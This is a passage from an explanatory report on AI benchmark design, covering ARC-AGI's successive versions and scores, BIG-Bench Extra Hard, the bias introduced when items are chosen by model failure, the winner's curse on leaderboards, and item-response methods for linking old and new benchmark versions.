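The table also shows why a drop in scores is weak evidence that a particular repair worked. Icecuber relies on brute-force search, and its score fell by a factor of about 11. But the score of o3, which doesn't work that way, fell by a factor of about 18. The new tasks were clearly harder, but these results can't show that they were especially resistant to search.

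Progress was fast once it began. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that the winner of the 2025 competition reached 24% in November. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per task, with software that made the model check and revise its answers. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, and in November GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's results page.

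The top five scores on that page range from 93.8% to 95.8%. That gap is only about 0.7 standard errors, even with a sample size of all 120 tasks instead of the reduced one in Akhtar and colleagues' index. People have solved every task, so the ceiling must be close to 100%, which makes ARC-AGI-2 saturated rather than stagnant. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic were already within about three points of each other in July 2026, so the benchmark separated the best models for at most 16 months.

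The follow-up to ARC-AGI-1 still separates weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on it and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3%, a gap three times as large as on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-1 now does little to separate the top models, where ten entries all score exactly 98.5%. These models may all be failing the same one or two tasks, which would be a good reason to audit those tasks.

Systems that run without internet access on modest hardware improved just as much. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition's winner scored 91.25% on the private tasks and that three other teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model, running on four graphics processors for twelve hours. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary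 choices, such as having separate agents write and test programs and another agent revise their answers.

### Skill or familiarity

High scores don't prove that models have overcome the three weaknesses. The public and private tasks came from similar distributions so that a score on one set would predict a score on the other. But this also meant a developer could have a model write and solve thousands of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically, and train it on the ones that passed. The model would then be familiar with the kind of task in the private set, even though it hadn't seen those particular tasks.

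Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. ARC-AGI tasks represent each colour by a number. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its written reasoning matched the numbers to the correct colours, although the prompt never mentioned ARC-AGI or the colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the training helped, which Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure.

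The leaderboard gives each model a single ARC-AGI-2 score, not one for each of the three weaknesses, so it doesn't show which weakness models overcame first or whether their remaining errors have anything in common.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test set-up

For the next version of its benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the puzzles with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of them, each with several levels. A player sees a coloured grid and takes one action per turn, without instructions or a stated goal. The games therefore test skills that the older puzzles left out, such as exploring and working out the goal.

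The foundation also tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for each private one, but ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less.

The scoring changed as well. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a model completes it in a actions, the model's score for the level is

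(h/a)²

with a cap for models that beat the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and taking five times as many earns 4%. Later levels count for more, so the first of five levels contributes only a fifteenth of a game's score. A model that completed just the first level of every game, with twice the human number of actions, would score about 1.7%.

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, which means that models were making almost no progress beyond the introductory levels. However, this score isn't comparable with getting 0.5% of answers right. When a new version changes both the tasks and the scoring rule, part of any drop in scores comes from the new rule.

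About six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels and wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand. The 99.9% score was achieved with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. In the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

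The next table compares three later models. It combines ARC Prize's results with standard-set-up scores from Faisal.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapter, the three models' scores are as close together as on the older versions. In the standard set-up, their scores differ by up to 31 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads.

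Part of what looked like a weakness in exploring new games was therefore a loss of memory between turns. OpenAI had made this argument in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how retaining the model's reasoning and compressing its history improved GPT-5.6's results. The standard set-up is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and it may reward good note-taking. For someone who can switch such settings on, the adapter scores are probably a better guide to what the models can do.

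The foundation had a reason to be wary of extra software. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University had built a system that let a model search its own history with code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as evidence that people can build knowledge of particular games into such systems. An adapter that only preserves a model's reasoning is less open to this objection, because it contains no advice about the games.

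The unfamiliar private games didn't make ARC-AGI-3 last longer than ARC-AGI-2, at least when models could keep their reasoning. They do make the high scores more convincing, because familiarity with the public games explains less of the result. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027. Faisal says the new benchmark will test whether AI can both come up with new ideas and apply known ones.

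### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

A designer who doesn't know exactly where models are weak can keep the old list of skills and make each task harder. BIG-Bench was a large collection of tasks from many research groups. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that its subset BIG-Bench Hard contained 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. By early 2025, the best models had nearly perfect scores on many of these tasks.

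*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each task in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests a similar skill. At launch, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. Unlike ARC-AGI-2, the new benchmark showed clear differences between models from the start.

These scores are harmonic means. For n tasks with accuracies x₁ to xₙ, the harmonic mean is

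n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

which is much lower than an ordinary average if the model does badly on any task. With accuracies of 90% and 10% on two tasks, the ordinary average is 50% but the harmonic mean is 18%. A single score of zero would make the whole result zero, which is presumably why the official version includes an adjustment. The measure suits a search for blind spots because a model can't make up for one weak skill by excelling at another. But part of the difference between these scores and ordinary averages on the old benchmark comes from the formula.

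It is less clear how long BIG-Bench Extra Hard has kept separating the best models. In September 2026, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* still described the strongest models' scores as "modest". That would suggest room for improvement 19 months after the launch, but the description is general, and some of the models released that autumn may have done much better.

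Replacing every task with a harder version keeps the range of skills the same, which makes it easy to see what the new benchmark covers but leaves any gaps in the old one unfilled. If BIG-Bench Hard had no task on recognising unanswerable questions, harder versions of its tasks wouldn't add one. A harder task may also require a skill the original didn't. Lengthening a logic puzzle to make it harder, for example, may cause a model to fail because it loses track of the text, even if its logic is sound.

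### Longer and harder tasks

Epoch AI recommends a different approach. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual recipe for reasoning tests no longer works. The recipe calls for text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within several hours. The post suggests giving up at least one of these features:

- Tests can include images. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40% in May 2026.
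- Tasks can take much longer. A model might play a long series of card games to see whether it improves with practice, or write a compiler that performs as well as the ones programmers use.
- People can grade the results. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. A law review or a short-story competition could do something similar.
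- Tasks can go beyond what experts can do. A benchmark can use unsolved maths problems whose solutions a program can check, or ask for the fastest possible version of a piece of software.

None of these guarantees that a benchmark will stay useful for long. On one test that fills a model's memory with data, the best score jumped from below 40% to 80% with the release of Claude Mythos. Famous unsolved problems may not stay unsolved either. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Once a solution is public, the problem can no longer be used to compare new models fairly. Optimisation tasks avoid this because a better result is usually still possible.

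Longer tasks also cost more to run and take longer to grade, so a benchmark can include fewer of them. With 30 tasks and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

Filtering raises a benchmark's difficulty with less work. MMLU-Pro, for example, dropped questions that more than half of a panel of models had answered correctly, though this can bias the remaining set.

### The case against hunting for weaknesses

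Critics object that testing models on tasks chosen to defeat them shows little about whether they are useful, since few jobs involve puzzles with coloured grids. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Its performance on the benchmark's games was therefore a poor guide to its mathematical ability.

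Epoch AI has a related doubt about trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. It suggests in a post that AI systems would probably notice such mistakes during a larger task, even if not at the first attempt. This is plausible for mistakes that cause an obvious problem later, but the terminal agents in Suvarna and colleagues' study often checked their results only weakly. Epoch AI also later found in its own tests that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

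The designers of ARC-AGI reply that they didn't set out to measure usefulness. The foundation defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it designs each version to measure the remaining gap between people and AI. By Chollet's standard, the gap will have closed when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The designers therefore expect each version to saturate. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating it wouldn't mean the gap had closed.

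The foundation also argues that its tests have picked up important changes early. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low while developers made language models much larger, then jumped when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning later made coding agents far more useful. This counts in favour of the first version, but it is one case, and the foundation is arguing in hindsight. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 didn't mean models would need years to catch up.

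The two strategies may also be converging. The foundation plans for ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI can produce new ideas, which most people don't find easy either. That would be a change of direction, and closer to Epoch AI's suggestion of aiming beyond human experts.

To find out whether a model can do a job, an evaluator should give it samples of that job. If the model fails, the result usually won't show why, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its post that shorter reasoning tests are still useful for identifying the cause. Suppose an agent produces a bad financial report because it misread a chart. A set of short questions about similar charts would be as narrow as an ARC puzzle, but it would test a weakness that is already known to have caused a failure in real work.

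## How choosing items by model failure distorts a benchmark

The easiest way to make a harder version of a benchmark is to run current models on a large pool of candidate items and keep the ones they fail. This can distort the new scores because some failures happen by chance, and because the models used to select the items are often among those the new benchmark compares.

### Failures that happen by chance

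Suppose a model always fails 20 of 1,000 items and has a 97% chance of passing each of the other 980. In one run, it fails those 20 and about 29 others (3% of 980), for a total of about 49 failures. In a second run, it fails the same 20 but only about one of those 29.

The model scores about 95% overall in both runs, because in the second run it passes about 28 items that it failed in the first and fails about 28 that it passed. But if the evaluator builds a new benchmark from the 49 items the model failed in the first run, the model's score on that benchmark rises from 0% in the first run to about 58% in the second, although the model hasn't changed.

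Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people select items for an extreme result that was partly due to chance, the next result on the same items will usually be less extreme. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares this to flipping many fair coins ten times each. About one coin in a thousand will land heads every time and look rigged, and only new flips can show that it is fair.

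Engstrom and colleagues studied ImageNet-v2, a follow-up test whose makers tried to choose photographs as easy to recognise as those in ImageNet. The makers judged this by the share of people who agreed with each photograph's label, but only about ten people saw each one. The candidate photographs were less clear on average than ImageNet's, so more of those with high agreement had reached it by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new people, average agreement was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one, although the first measurements had put the new set slightly ahead. Models had scored 11.7 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet, and correcting for the selection bias explained about 8 of those points.

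The share of a model's failures due to chance varies widely. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, *cua-speedrun* (2026) repeated a computer-use test five times, and *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) ran models three times on data-analysis tasks. The table shows how many of the failures in an average run were on tasks the model failed every time, calculated from these papers' results.

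| Model | Test | Attempts per task | Failures in an average run | Share on tasks it failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld (50 tasks) | 5 | 6.4 | 94% |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 5 | 182.5 | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | CausalDS (34 tasks marked right or wrong) | 3 | 11.3 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | CausalDS (the same 34 tasks) | 3 | 1.3 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra has both the highest and the lowest figures in the table, so an evaluator can't assume that a strong model's failures are mostly lasting or mostly chance. However, the lowest figure, 0%, is based on only four failures.

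Individual results can change between runs even when the total score stays the same. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed between pass and fail. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and was inconsistent on the other 16. Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose its most likely next word every time, but Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at that setting as at the usual ones.

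Candidate items for a new benchmark therefore need repeated runs, but only if the model failed them the first time. In the 1,000-item example, a second run on the 49 failures leaves about 21 failures, of which 20 are lasting. After a third run, almost no chance failures remain.

A strict rule such as "failed three times out of three" also discards items that the model often, but not always, fails. An item it fails half the time has only a one in eight chance of being kept, although a 50% failure rate is a real weakness. It is better to record each item's failure rate and then set a minimum for inclusion. Whatever the rule, the model's published score should come from a new run, because the runs used to select the items understate its ability.

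Repeated runs don't remove items with a wrong answer key, so the remaining candidates still need an audit. If five of the 20 lasting failures have wrong keys, they make up about 10% of the original 49 candidates but 24% of the 21 left after a second run.

### How a model's vote lowers its own score

Suppose models A and B each always fail 20 of the 1,000 items, with no overlap between the two sets. On a benchmark made of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, however many times the evaluator reruns them. These scores are accurate for the 20 items, but they make two equally good models look very different.

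Benchmark makers can reduce this problem by filtering items with a panel of several models, where each model's pass or fail on an item counts as a vote on whether to keep it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, uses a made-up panel of four models to show that the problem doesn't go away. The panel keeps an item if fewer than two of its models pass it. The table shows when A's vote changes whether the panel keeps an item.

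| Number of other members (B, C and D) that pass the item | If A fails it | If A passes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept |
| One | Kept | Removed |
| Two or three | Removed | Removed |

A's result affects whether an item is kept only when exactly one of the other models passes it. In those cases, the benchmark keeps the items A fails and drops the ones it passes.

Suppose A passes 6 of the 30 items that all the other models fail, and 10 of the 20 items that exactly one other model passes. The panel keeps all 30 items in the first group but only the 10 in the second group that A fails. A therefore gets 6 of the 40 items right, or 15%.

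Suppose an outside model, E, replaces A on the panel. E also passes 10 of the 20 contested items, including five that A passes. The panel still keeps 40 items, but A now passes five of the 10 contested ones that remain. A scores 11 out of 40, or 27.5%, so voting had lowered its score by 12.5 points.

Li proves that this can never work in the model's favour. Let n be the number of items the panel keeps when A votes. If E takes A's place, x of these items drop out and y new ones come in. A fails all of the x items and passes all of the y items. If s is A's score on the set chosen with E, then A's penalty for voting is

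(x·s + y·(1 − s)) / n

In the example, this is (5 × 0.275 + 5 × 0.725)/40, or 12.5 points. Nothing in the formula can be negative, so A's own vote can't raise its score, whatever the panel or the threshold.

The result applies only if the benchmark scores the same answers that were used as votes. If A answers the items again, it tends not to repeat its chance failures, and the formula no longer guarantees a penalty. Experiments are needed to measure how large the penalty is and how much of it remains in new answers.

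### Measuring the penalty

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the extreme case, where a single model filters the items. Their method trains many simple classifiers on that model's internal representation of the items, then removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. They repeated this with 18 different models as the filter and tested all 18 on the remaining items.

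The filtered sets were harder for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, the inference dataset whose shortcuts HANS exposed. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, not far from the 33% expected from guessing. The ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. Nearly all the models fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did, and none rose. The scored copy and the filter's copy each received further training separately, so reusing the same answers can't fully explain the drop.

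Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more items on which human annotators disagreed. They couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but the disagreement is another reason to audit a filtered set.

Li's study, from November 2026, measured the penalty for larger panels. It used archived results for 124 models on the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Li formed random panels and kept the tasks that fewer than half of each panel solved, which is one of the rules behind the benchmark's harder subset, BigCodeBench-Hard. Voting lowered each member's score by an average of 4.07 points on panels of 8 models and 0.39 points on panels of 96. The penalty was roughly 35 points divided by the number of models, so a panel of 20 would lower each member's score by a little under 2 points.

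The penalties were higher on MMLU, where Li used MMLU-Pro's rule of removing questions that more than half of the panel answered correctly. The penalty was 6.48 points with a panel of 8 models and 1.03 with a panel of 64. When the best models are only a point or two apart, a penalty of 4 to 6 points for models on the panel could easily determine which one ranks first.

Part of the penalty carries over to answers that weren't used in the filtering. BigCodeBench has two prompt formats, a detailed description of each task and a shorter instruction. When panels of 8 voted with their answers to the detailed prompts, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their answers to the short prompts. Across panel sizes, and with the two formats swapped, 31% to 34% of the penalty carried over.

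This third presumably reflects lasting weaknesses, while the rest comes from chance and the wording of the prompt. If models answered the same prompts again, more than a third of the penalty would probably remain, because the wording would be the same. A fresh run should therefore make panel members' scores fairer, but not completely fair.

Li also tested whether a panel disadvantages other models from its members' families. When a panel of eight included four models from one family, such as Qwen, other models in that family scored an average of 0.66 points lower than when the panel included only one model from that family. The effect was statistically clear for six of the seven families but always less than one point, so it would matter only for models that were already nearly tied.

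### The questions that MMLU-Pro kept

MMLU-Pro's makers filtered questions this way, using a panel of eight models, four of them versions of Llama-2, and then reviewed the remaining questions. Of the 14,042 original MMLU questions, 6,580 are still in MMLU-Pro with the same text.

Li checked whether models ranked differently on these questions than on MMLU as a whole. The comparison covered five of the eight panel models and 70 systems that weren't derived from any panel model. Li also looked at later models that other developers built from panel models. The table shows how many pairs of models changed order, and how many would be expected to on a random set of questions of the same size.

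| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Changed order on the kept questions | Changed order on random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 panel and unrelated models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| Only those scoring at least 30% on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |
| A Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated model | 770 | 315 | 1–9 |

Most rankings of stronger models held. Among models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is no more than a random selection could cause. Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results, but with good reason. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The 31 weakest of the unrelated systems all scored between 24.2% and 27.3%, so their order on the kept questions is mostly noise.

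The Llama-2 result is harder to dismiss. Random questions matched for difficulty and for the position of the right answer changed the order of only 34 to 44 of the 770 pairs, far fewer than 315. With all the descendants included, Li found 36 reversals that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs. In all 36, the model that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

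The five panel models themselves did 1.68 points worse on the kept questions than their overall MMLU scores would suggest. The effect ranged from a loss of 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b to a gain of 1.06 points for Yi-6B. MMLU-Pro's published data don't show whether the panel or the human reviewers removed a question, so the human review may also have contributed to these results.

These are old models, and MMLU-Pro's final version has up to ten options per question, which lowers the score that guessing would give. But the same thing could happen with a new benchmark. If its builders use the current leading models to filter candidate items until those models fail most of what is left, weaker models may score near guessing level, and models built from the ones used for filtering may rank too low.

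### The winner's curse

A leaderboard's top score is biased for a similar reason, but upward. Suppose five models would each get 80% right on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the five scores will average about 82%, which is 2 points above the top model's true accuracy. In practice models tend to fail the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together and the bias is smaller.

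This is known as the winner's curse, and Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, propose a way to correct for it. They imitate the luck of the draw by making many smaller benchmarks out of the real one. If the benchmark has N tasks, each smaller version has m tasks drawn at random, where m is about N^0.9. For 500 tasks, m is 268, and the same task can appear more than once. They rank the models on each smaller version and note how far the winner's score there exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. The correction is

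√(m/N) × (average excess)

and they subtract it from the leader's published score. The square root is needed because scores on smaller benchmarks are noisier, which makes the excess larger. Xu and colleagues use smaller versions because full-sized ones would treat the observed gaps between nearly tied models as real, when those gaps are themselves partly luck.

In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers their score by 0.9 points to 78.3%. The third-place entry drops from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the lead shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1. During 2025 the benchmark's top score rose 13 times, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the leaders' 0.9-point correction.

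Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was for a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing a leader on one half and scoring it on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method can overcorrect, and it doesn't account for differences between runs or training on the test data.

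The two biases add up if an evaluator builds a follow-up benchmark from the old leader's failures. The leader's old score is probably too high because it was the top score, and its new score is too low because the evaluator used its failures to help choose the items. Some of its drop between the versions would occur even if the new items tested nothing new.

### Reducing the bias

A larger panel gives each vote less influence. Going from 8 to 96 models cut the penalty on BigCodeBench by about 90%. Adding models takes little work if the candidates come from an existing benchmark with archived results, but for new items someone has to run every panel model on every candidate. A larger panel doesn't remove the part of the penalty that comes from votes by models related to a member, which stayed between 0.09 and 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and between 0.25 and 1.26 on MMLU.

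Choosing models from many families helps with this. In Li's experiment, it reduced the disadvantage for the family that had held half the seats, but Li didn't test whether the resulting rankings were more accurate. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining different models, but note that this wouldn't stop the filter from favouring items that people disagree about.

Another option is to select items using some models and score others, so that no model affects the choice of items it is scored on. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this when studying whether the choice of items favours particular model families. They split the models in half by who released them, selected items using one half and scored the other, then swapped the halves. They kept the items on which each family did about as well as its general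 ability would predict, rather than the hardest items.

The overall rankings stayed similar, but models with close scores often swapped places. In four of the five benchmarks, the order reversed for 31% to 47% of pairs from different model families that had been within one point of each other. Random selections of the same length and similar difficulty typically reversed 11% to 25% of such pairs. A lead of less than a point can therefore depend on which items a benchmark includes, even if neither model's failures were used to choose them.

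Separating the two groups means that the two halves answer different items, so the evaluator can't directly compare a model from one half with a model from the other. To compare all the newest models on the same items, the evaluator has to use older models to select the items, but the new models may no longer fail where the older ones did. A new model may also inherit weaknesses from an older one on the panel, as the Llama-2 descendants did.

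An evaluator can check for distortion by drawing a random sample of the candidate items before filtering and keeping them as controls, whether or not the models pass them. If two models are in a different order on the controls than on the filtered items, the filter may be responsible, but the change may also be an ordinary effect of using different items. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models on different combinations of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks.

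The control sample has to be large to be useful. With 300 control items and two models that are about 90% accurate, the standard error of the gap between them is about 2.4 points, so a 4-point penalty for one of them would be hard to distinguish from noise. The evaluator could get a clearer answer by averaging over all the models in the panel and comparing them with similar models outside it.

Evaluators don't always need to filter questions by whether models fail them. If models get only 60% of questions about overlapping objects right, they will fail about 40% of a random set of new questions on this subject, and the evaluator can keep the whole set. The choice of subject still puts the models that revealed the weakness at some disadvantage, but no question is kept or dropped because of a model's answer.

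If a benchmark uses a filter, its makers should publish the panel's members, their model families, the rule (including how it treats ties) and every vote. They should also report panel members' scores separately from other models' scores, as Li recommends. Anyone could then replace one member with an outside model, apply the rule again and see how much the replaced member's score changes. Nobody can do this for MMLU-Pro, because the panel's votes aren't available.

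## Relating the new version's scores to the old and to real use

If the best model scores 95% on the old version of a benchmark and 40% on the new one, the drop shows only that the new items are harder for that model. But if the 95% came from last year's model and the 40% from this year's, the two scores don't show which model is better.

Equal scores can mislead in the same way. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that the same score on two different sets of items represents two different levels of ability. Its example is Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models, whose first and second versions have no common scale. The paper suggests using BIG-Bench results to link the two versions, since those results are partly comparable across them.

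The makers of a follow-up version can plan such a link by reusing some of the old items, which are called anchor items.

### The item response model

An item response model puts both versions on one scale. It gives the chance that a model answers an item correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. This is the formula Land used to look for wrong answer keys, with the lowest chance set to 0 and the highest to 1. Ability and difficulty share a scale. As Ai2's *Fluid Benchmarking* explains, an item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and its discrimination is how sharply it separates models of different ability. If a is 1, a model one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of passing, and a model three units above has a 95% chance.

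The scale has no natural zero. Only the difference θ − b matters, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the chances unchanged. An evaluator who fits the formula to each version separately therefore gets two scales with different zero points, and needs the anchors to find the gap between them.

### Linking two versions

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose a is 1 for every item and the ordinary items within each version are equally hard. Each fit sets the difficulty of its ordinary items to 0. Three anchors appear in both versions.

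| Anchor | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | −1.7 | 3.2 |
| Second | 2.5 | −0.9 | 3.4 |
| Third | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 |

The average difference is 3.3, so the evaluator converts any value on the new scale to the old scale by adding 3.3. The new version's ordinary items therefore have a difficulty of 3.3 on the old scale, compared with 0 for the old version's.

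Model A scored 95% on the old ordinary items, which puts its ability at about 2.9. The formula predicts that it will score 1/(1 + exp(0.4)), or 40%, on the new ones. Models B and C have taken only the new version, but the link gives the scores they would probably get on the old one.

| Model | Score on the new version | Ability, new scale | Ability, old scale | Expected score on the old version |
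|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | −0.4 | 2.9 | 95% |
| B | 60% | 0.4 | 3.7 | 98% |
| C | 30% | −0.8 | 2.5 | 92% |

B is better than A, and C is worse. B's 20-point lead on the new version would be about 3 points on the old one.

Real items differ in difficulty and discrimination, so an evaluator has to calculate P for each item and average the results. If the two scales use different units, the link needs a multiplier as well as a shift.

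In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues avoid the separate fits. When a new dataset joins a collection of benchmarks, they hold the old anchors' parameters fixed and estimate only the new items' parameters, which puts the new items directly on the old scale. They tested this on results from 395 models on six datasets and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, their predictions of a model's full score were off by 2 to 3 points on average.

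At that size, the method ranked models little better than averaging 100 random questions. On the six datasets, its rank correlation with the full results was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for random questions. On MMLU, it was 0.98 for both methods. The main benefit of the anchors is therefore the common scale.

Habba and colleagues also found that anchors should cover the whole range of difficulty. Choosing the items with the highest discrimination instead gave much larger errors. On the six datasets, the method needed results from about 100 models to be reliable, and 25 were too few. The researchers added the datasets in random order, so the later ones weren't systematically harder. A benchmark's next version usually is harder, so linking its scores to the old version's may work less well.

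### Linking through shared models

If the two versions share no items, evaluators can run the same models on both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this approach to join subsets of a large benchmark, since every model answers every item.

The link between two versions' scores can be estimated only roughly from a handful of models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines seven models with results on two versions of a test by the research organisation METR, which estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. When one model's task length was double another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one, so a single correction factor for all models would be wrong. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 2.0 to 2.6.

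For six models tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa found that a constant shift between the two sets of scores fits well on the log-odds scale that θ uses, but not on percentages. An evaluator would need roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both benchmarks to detect a 10% departure from a constant shift.

### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same equation to whole benchmarks:

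score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope of the benchmark's curve. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Two benchmarks can share a scale even if no model has been tested on both, as long as models tested on other benchmarks connect them. The researchers set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

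On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). No single benchmark could show such a long trend, because each is too hard for early models or too easy for later ones.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses this method with different units, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150. The two-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra is therefore a tenth of the gap between those older models. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, used a similar approach in its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On its scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 200 points higher has a 75% chance.

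For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' equation explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills. An evaluator could look for a weakness where a score falls far below the prediction.

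A benchmark's difficulty is hardest to estimate when the benchmark is new. If nearly every model scores close to zero, as on ARC-AGI-2 in its first months, many difficulty estimates fit the results about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### Where linking fails

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that the item response formula gives a more able model a higher chance of success on each item. A blind spot is an exception to this rule. Like any other average, a linked score therefore can't replace the results for individual slices.

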